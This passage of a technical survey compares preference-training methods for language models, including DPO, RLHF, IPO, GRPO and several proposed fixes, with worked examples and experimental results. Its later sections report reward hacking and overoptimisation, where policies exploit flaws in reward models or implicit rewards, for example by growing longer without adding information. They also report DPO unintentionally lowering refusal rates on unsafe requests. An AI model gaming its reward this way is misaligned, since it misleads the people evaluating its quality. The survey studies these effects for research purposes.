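| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

IPO gave similar results. The experiments used one prompt and one token per answer, so the cause can't be conflicting examples or long responses. Razin and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents tokens. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, what they share cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some other token's score more than the preferred token's.

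In a one-dimensional example, "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its state in the positive direction, since −1 − (−2) = 1. A step of size 1 therefore raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. If the model starts at 80% "No" and 10% for each of the others, two such steps leave "No" at 13% and "Yes" at 87%. DPO's loss falls throughout, because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never".

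DPO can also make a model refuse less often even when refusals are the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt in the training set, and the researchers labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

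The remedy was to remove pairs whose two responses are too similar, as measured by CHES, a score that compares the model's internal states while it processes each response. Across subsets of a general preference dataset, higher CHES scores went with larger falls in the preferred response's probability, while the number of edits separating the two texts barely predicted those falls. Training with DPO on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates, as intended. Adding an ordinary imitation term for the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

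The exact RLHF solution can also lower the preferred response's probability, so a fall isn't always a fault. In the drain example at β = 0.5, B drops from 40% to 33% although raters prefer it to A, because C scores even higher. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should rarely give either.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated training on 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The comparisons covered 50 of the responses and left out the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised the probability of the best one, because the shared features let them generalise. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features and the data covered half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the unseen half, although it had no information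 about how good those responses were.

Displacement therefore helps if the direction that separates the preferred response from the rejected one also leads to better responses elsewhere. When both responses were refusals, that direction led towards compliance. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record.

Guo and colleagues try to fix the total directly. They prove that, with full data, DPO's loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises each response's log-probability in proportion to how far its average win rate exceeds one half. The second is a regulariser that does not depend on the labels and pulls the implicit rewards of every pair of responses towards equality. Standard DPO computes both terms only on labelled pairs, so the regulariser does not penalise a shift towards responses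 outside the data.

Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) restores the missing part with little computation. It groups all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The version for preference pairs treats the hyper response as tied with every labelled response. In the drain example, the hyper response is D. The regulariser for B and D is zero when their implicit rewards match and 7.2 after D's probability rises to 90%, so it now penalises the shift.

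In experiments on Mistral-7B, with the best β for each method, PRO scored 20.2% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0% against 19.2%. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions. PRO also raised the probability of preferred responses during training. However, it treats unlabelled responses as a single group, so probability could still move from a harmless response to a harmful one within the group, as long as the total stayed the same. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor risk because most unlabelled responses start out extremely improbable.

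### What the data has to cover

Offline training can fail to control KL divergence even when it learns the rewards almost perfectly. Song and colleagues assume that, on the responses the reference model produces, DPO's implicit rewards are close to the true ones, including the constant that comparisons don't determine. Suppose the implicit rewards of A, B and C are all 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, this reduces each probability by 9.5%, and the missing 9.5% can go to D. If the reference model never produces D, the divergence is infinite. The same holds for IPO. Real language models give every text some probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can be very large.

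Song and colleagues prove that an offline method needs global coverage to rule this out, meaning that no policy training could reach may give any response more than some fixed multiple of its probability in the data. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty keeps it there. The policy RLHF settles on must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, so its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in reward, and the divergence is at most the range of the rewards divided by β. In the drain example, that limit is 2 nats at β = 1, and the actual divergence is 0.26 nats.

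This argument assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. If D's score were enormous, RLHF would move to D as well. Song and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while DPO has no separate score to clip.

They also propose a compromise, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss, and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. The results for summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, were:

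| Model | Method | Win rate | Divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage.

Even a well-enforced KL penalty is a weak guard against drift, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that offline training drifts because existing methods use the data badly, not because the data holds too little information. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with $z$ itself. In the DPO loss, this means replacing $\log z$ with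 $z + \log z$ and clipping the resulting margins.

With rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the new penalty the limit is roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For the drain rewards at β = 0.1, that is about 21 instead of 485 million. With ideal data, the two methods give:

| β | Method | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful |
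|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% |
| 1 | χPO | 35.1% | 47.2% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | χPO | 0.0% | 21.5% | 78.5% |

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. They also prove that adding an imitation term to DPO doesn't achieve this for realistic models, although such a term did stop the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The guarantee for χPO requires differences in implicit reward to stay within a fixed range, which is a much stronger safeguard under χPO's formula than under DPO's. If D took 90% of the probability, its implicit reward at β = 1 would be about 900,000 under χPO, compared with 13.7 under DPO. The number of comparisons needed still grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards, and the proof assumes that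 the model can represent the ideal policy.

### When the model can't represent the solution

In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan explains that DPO's derivation assumes the model can adjust the probability of each response independently. This is doubtful for any language model. A real model has a few billion weights and vastly more possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others.

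Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the best available approximation to the true rewards, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the policy can raise the second response, the best one, only by lowering the first. It starts with a third on each. At β = 1, with unlimited and accurate labels, the outcome depends on which comparison dominates the dataset:

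| Training | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |
| DPO, mostly second against third | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.75 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 |

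When most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. This happens even though every label is accurate and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The reference model also gives all three responses equally often, so even the best possible coverage doesn't guarantee a good result. RLHF avoids the problem here because it learns the rewards separately and then finds the θ that best balances them against the penalty. This assumes that the reward model scores the responses correctly, which it may not.

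Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data an extra adjustable number and adds it to the response's implicit reward in the loss. A constraint lets these numbers absorb only reward differences that would not change what RLHF does with the same policy. In the example, the rewards 1, 2 and 0 split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can represent, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which the extra numbers absorb. At β = 1, θ then settles at −0.5 whichever pair dominates, and the probability of the best response rises to 50.6%. This is below RLHF's 66.4% because the method relies on an approximation that holds when β is large and the policy stays near its starting point.

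The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of questions correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller when training used questions from MMLU-Pro itself, at 46.6% and 52.0% respectively. The experiments did not vary how often each pair appeared, so they do not show whether AuxDPO scored higher because it removes DPO's dependence on pair frequencies.

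## What does a separate reward model add?

A reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses, so it can't contain any information about people's preferences that the pairs lack. Sampling fresh responses from the policy doesn't add any either, because the reward model labels them, not people. Yet in comparisons, training with a reward model usually produces a better language model than DPO does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why.

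The usual argument that RLHF and DPO share a solution assumes plentiful labels that cover every response. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods share their solutions on any dataset, however small or patchy, if training is exact, the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, and the language model can represent the best policy. Under these conditions, poor data harms both methods equally.

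### A controlled comparison

Many earlier studies compared DPO with PPO, so they changed the optimiser as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both offline and online training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, always starting from the same supervised model. For offline training, they ran DPO on the human preference pairs. For online training, they fitted a reward model to those pairs, again starting from the supervised model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on pairs of the best and worst summaries.

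With GPT-4o as the judge, online training from the supervised model beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, more than a second pass over the human pairs did. To check that the online models weren't just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, the researchers measured how well each policy fitted the human preferences, minus a KL penalty. Online training scored higher on this measure too.

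### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues accept that offline DPO's poor control of KL divergence contributes to the gap, but it doesn't appear to explain all of it. Both sides of their comparison used the same form of regularisation, and adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as Song and colleagues did with HyPO, doesn't close the whole gap.

Fresh samples might also make the optimum easier to find, even though they contain no new information, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original digits already determine the answer. If so, more of these redundant samples should help further. But when the researchers nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding prompts, the win rate barely moved.

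Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy. But online training from the supervised model now only matched offline DPO, so some of the original advantage may have come from who wrote the summaries or who judged them.

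The last of these explanations is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models also did better on new pairs from the same source as the training data. DPO's implicit reward did worst, and an implicit reward without a reference model fell in between. The ranking was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many sampled summaries. These results help explain why online training works, but not why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ in accuracy.

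### Judging as the easier task

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. Checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, for example, is easier than knowing which way to turn at every junction. A network can learn a simple reward from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks only for a policy that is best under that reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that are not best under any simple reward.

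The argument depends on the tendency of large networks to learn simple functions when those fit the data, so the reward model doesn't have to be smaller than the policy. Simple functions seem to be enough for judging summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.

If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested two such cases:

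- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens to choose, writing is hardly harder than judging. Online training improved the offline DPO policy by about one percentage point at most.
- **Word overlap as the reward.** The metric ROUGE-L measures how much of a human-written summary a model reproduces in the right order. A judge has to know the human summary, and a writer who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

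Both results match the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Very short summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and the reward model for word overlap may have been inaccurate. Under the hypothesis, the gap should also disappear with unlimited data, but in the experiments it stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. The researchers' explanation is that even the full dataset was far too small.

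### Why token-by-token choices are harder to learn

A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time. It therefore needs a value for each possible token, and that value depends on everything that might follow. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives the value that the best policy needs:

$$q(\text{token}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{next} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q(\text{next})/\beta}\big]$$

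For the last token, $q$ is the reward of the whole response. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the refusal A begins with "Sorry", while the safe answer B and the dangerous answer C both begin with "First". The reference model uses each opening half the time, and after "First" it continues with B 80% of the time and C 20%. At β = 1, "Sorry" has a value of 0, and the value of "First" is

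$$\log(0.8\,e^{1} + 0.2\,e^{2}) = 1.30$$

The best policy therefore opens with "First" 78.5% of the time, which is the combined share of B and C in the shared solution.

The rewards of 0, 1 and 2 don't depend on the reference model or on β, but the value of "First" depends on both. It would be 1.62 if the reference model continued with B and C equally often, and 1.84 if the split stayed the same but β were 0.1. A real response has hundreds of tokens, and the policy has to represent a value like this at every step. A policy is therefore more likely than a reward model of the same size to be unable to represent its target.

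DPO's implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, so fitting that reward doesn't avoid this difficulty. Swamy and colleagues point out that a simple formula converts token values into a policy, but computing those values from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO has to learn the solution directly from the preference pairs.

### How much data each method needs

The more complicated target can also take more data to learn. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a task in which a model writes two tokens. Each token has $d$ measurable features, but only $k$ affect the reward for the first token. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a DPO policy can't, because the value of the first token also includes the value of what may follow, which generally depends on all $d$ features.

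Suppose only $k$ of $d$ features matter. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is at most around $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for the reward model and at least around $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, then, ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes at most about 9,200 comparisons with a reward model and at least about 100,000 with DPO.

This advantage holds only if the reward model's training method favours solutions with few active features, which the standard logistic loss doesn't do by itself. In this example, the two bounds also cross at about 1.1 million comparisons, beyond which they no longer guarantee that the reward model is more accurate. Still, the researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety comparisons. Ordinary reward modelling was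 more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce.

### When each method wins

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the better method depends on which network is too limited to represent its target:

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO may not |
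| Too limited | Adequate | DPO reaches the best policy; RLHF may not |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

The three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, in which DPO could make the best response the least likely, belongs in the second row. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* adds that fresh samples don't always fix DPO's problems in that case. But when both networks are too limited in the same way, online DPO can beat both standard DPO and RLHF, because it trains on responses from the current policy.

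The researchers tested these predictions by freezing parts of GPT-2-large, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they restricted the policy but lost when they restricted the reward model. It also lost when they restricted both, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

They interpret earlier comparisons the same way. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO consistently beat DPO, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could win with a good reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2023, which the researchers attribute to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because in that study DPO also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

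### How implicit rewards generalise

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward can score new responses. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with separate reward models, using three base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, each kind was more accurate about half the time. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

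The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues ran DPO on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, then sampled new responses, labelled them with one of the two reward models, and repeated the process. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were:

| Reward model used for new labels | Before training | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
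| Implicit | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to recognise good responses through its implicit reward without learning to write them, so a need to learn both can't be why an implicit reward might be less accurate. A model can score every correct answer at least δ points above every wrong one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 148 and the total probability starts at one in a billion, it can stay below one in six million. The exact RLHF policy would face the same limit if correct answers earned δ points more than wrong ones.

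The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. A Pythia model trained with the DPO loss distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet it never produced a valid route. This weakens Swamy and colleagues' account of why implicit rewards rank new pairs less accurately. It doesn't contradict their claim that good policies are harder to learn, since this model learned to judge routes but not to produce them.

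Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to wording. A separate reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "agree" at one point in a sentence can lower the probability of "concur" there, even though the two words mean the same thing.

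In one experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer four phrases of agreement to four phrases of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked every pair correctly, while implicit reward models ranked only about 2% correctly. That is far below chance, so training had made the implicit models prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

The effect was smaller on realistic data. Separate reward models trained on general chat were usually more accurate than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the test moved from chat to mathematics or code. Lin and colleagues' other datasets mostly contained chat and summaries, which may explain why they found a more consistent advantage for separate reward models.

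### Scores become comparisons again

A reward model scores each response separately, but reinforcement learning then uses these scores to compare responses. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each sampled response becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. If the drain rewards were 100, 101 and 102, every sample would receive a strong push, and chance differences in which responses came up would swamp the differences in reward. Developers therefore subtract a baseline $b$:

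$$\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the noise in the policy's updates. If the baseline doesn't depend on the response, the average update stays the same, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own responses. PPO trains another network, called a critic, to estimate the baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

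$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If the group contains A, B, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Adding 100 to every reward, or multiplying every reward by 10, would not change the advantages. Some versions only subtract the mean, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes, so the size of the differences between rewards still affects the advantages.

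Dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO optimises. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or 100. The reward term then matches the win-rate objective of Nash learning, apart from constants. Their analysis, which leaves out the limits GRPO places on each update, gives these results for the drain example at β = 1:

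| Method | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 29.3% | 39.1% | 31.6% |

If C's reward rose from 2 to 200, RLHF would give C almost every time, while the GRPO figures would stay the same. GRPO's unusual KL penalty, which acts like forward KL, also contributes to the difference. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO has the same solution as RLHF if developers use the ordinary KL penalty and stop dividing by the standard deviation.

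### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

The link is closest when every reward is 1 or 0, as in mathematics training. If $m$ of $K$ sampled answers are correct, GRPO's update, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{m(K-m)}}{K}\Big(\overline{\nabla \log \pi}_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\nabla \log \pi}_{\text{wrong}}\Big)$$

The bars denote averages over the correct and the wrong answers. DPO's update also subtracts the gradient for a worse response from the gradient for a better one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the two methods differ only in the positive weights they give the pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise describes GRPO as a weighted contrastive loss on samples from the previous policy.

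Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO works because of this contrast rather than because of an accurate baseline. Correct and wrong answers to the same prompt come from the same model, so their gradients share much of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part. If so, large groups shouldn't be essential. They found that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth as many samples and 21% of the training time.

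Methods that are equivalent up to positive weights can still produce different policies, because those weights and the choice of pairs determine where training ends up. DPO keeps widening the margin on a fixed pair as long as every label agrees. GRPO draws new samples as the policy changes, and a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong has no effect. With groups of 16, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.24 when only one is. GRPO therefore learns most from prompts that the policy gets right about half the time.

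### Preference training in recent models

Developers can use both methods in sequence. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, describes how several models released in 2025 used DPO:

| Model | Release | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, after supervised tuning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces, after supervised tuning |
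| Liquid AI's LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-adjusted DPO on partly fresh samples, before a final round of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | DPO combined with another offline loss, on data scored by a reward model |

Nemotron 3 shows that training with DPO can still involve a reward model. The reward model can choose or label the training data even if the policy never trains on its scores directly.

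Lambert observes that DPO rarely comes up in discussions of frontier models, and suggests that most large labs have the engineering resources for methods that reach higher peak performance. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that it works particularly well when the training data comes from many different teacher models. He also thinks the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

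## Does removing the reward model prevent reward hacking?

In RLHF, the policy can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, so that its score rises while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and in 2023 two researchers disagreed on the forum LessWrong about whether that solves the problem. They were commenting on the research organisation FAR AI's post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The post argues that many plans for making AI safe rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check the main system, and that these plans fail if the main system exploits its helpers.

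Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a serious problem for RLHF. He argued that if people keep labelling fresh responses, their labels will correct each flaw the policy finds, and the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy produces. He added that DPO should resolve the worry completely because it skips the reward model. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the post, thought the policy might exploit flaws faster than people could correct them. He also noted that DPO's derivation starts from the RLHF objective, so he expected the two methods to create similar incentives. He suspected, without much confidence, that reward hacking had become implicit rather than gone away. He suggested repeating an experiment that OpenAI researchers had run on RLHF the year before.

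### The 2022 baseline

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, to stand in for human raters, who would have cost too much. They used its scores to pick the winners of 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

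They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-$n$ gives these results in the drain example:

| $n$ | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.60 |
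| 3 | 12.5% | 60.4% | 27.1% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34.8% | 65.1% | 1.65 |
| 30 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 95.8% | 1.96 |

The average reward rises throughout, but the share of B peaks at $n = 3$ and then falls sharply. A little selection mostly replaces refusals with B, and more selection replaces B with C.

Gao and colleagues found the same kind of hump in their gold scores. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method, the change in gold score was close to

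$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that $d$, which is four times the divergence. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

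Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, yet its gold score peaked higher. The same divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

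Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but its gold score at that divergence was no better. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't improve the gold score it reaches at a given distance.

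Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold scores by itself. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then true quality would on average rise half as fast as the proxy score and would never fall. The proxy's errors must have been of another kind, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on the type of response.

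The experiment is a limited guide to current systems. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the gold model was itself a reward model, so any flaw it shared with its proxies would not show up in the results.

### The same test without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran essentially the test that Gleave had suggested. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO trains towards a fixed margin. SLiC minimises $\max(0,\, 1 - \text{margin})$, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches 1. GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries against those in the dataset.

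All three methods overoptimised. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a small β, which allows a large divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. After that, their win rates dropped while the divergence kept growing. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with the Gemma 2 2B model and with Anthropic's dialogue data.

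IPO generally ended at a lower divergence than DPO and SLiC for the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation. This fits the argument that DPO's ever-growing margins weaken the effect of β. But SLiC also stops widening a pair's margin at a fixed point, and it did no better than DPO. One possible reason is that a margin of 1 is a weak limit when β is small. At β = 0.01, the log-odds of the preferred response have to move by 100 before SLiC stops widening the margin.

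The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and overoptimised almost immediately. Under DPO the policy also serves as the implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The result is therefore consistent with the 2022 findings that larger reward models helped and policy size made little difference.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape found for best-of-$n$, fitted them about as well, so the formula's fit is only weak evidence that the underlying causes are the same.

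Lambert agrees that direct methods overoptimise, but thinks the trade-off is easier to manage because developers can work with a fixed KL divergence. The Pythia results support this only in part. A larger β led to a smaller KL divergence, but the divergence at a given β also depended on model size, loss function and training length.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that training exploits. Preferred responses are usually longer, so a model can learn to add length without adding information. Park and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer during DPO training after their win rate had stopped improving.

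Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward could be predicted from length alone. Length predicted far more of it in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and it also predicted more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features of the data.

With a length correction in the loss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had higher length-controlled win rates. It still overoptimised, possibly more than before, so length was only one of the features that training exploited.

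RLHF and preference-based optimisation can both favour longer responses, because both learn from comparisons in which longer responses tend to win. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier study in which PPO with length as its only reward did about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. Removing the reward model doesn't correct the bias in the comparisons.

### Training statistics that miss the decline

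During RLHF, developers can compare the proxy score with an independent measure of quality and look for the point where they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues found that the obvious measures to monitor in DPO, the loss and how often the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly, were not much use for this. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

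The probability of the preferred response is also hard to interpret. As it fell during training, win rates first improved and later declined. This is consistent with the finding that lost probability sometimes moves to better responses and sometimes to worse ones.

A low DPO loss can be misleading, as a small study of medical question answering shows. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), the rejected responses were randomly chosen wrong answers. The loss for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B fell almost to zero about 400 steps into training, but the models got only 60% and 63% of answers exactly right, 8 and 14 points lower than with ordinary supervised tuning. Llama-3.2-3B, which knew less to begin with, scored 64% with DPO and 57% with supervised tuning. The study describes the near-zero loss as a sign of early reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that random wrong answers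 are easy to tell from right ones, so models that already knew the subject had little to learn from them.

### What depends on GPT-4

The 2022 experiment used the same gold model to label the data and to judge the results, so a falling gold score clearly meant that training was missing its target. In the Pythia experiments, people labelled the data and GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4 judges summaries differently from the human raters, part of a fall in win rate could come from the policy matching the raters' preferences. Language-model judges are also biased towards long answers, which complicates any result involving length.

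The hump, the early peak and the rankings of methods and model sizes all depend on GPT-4's judgments, but the growth in KL divergence and the relationship between length and implicit reward do not.

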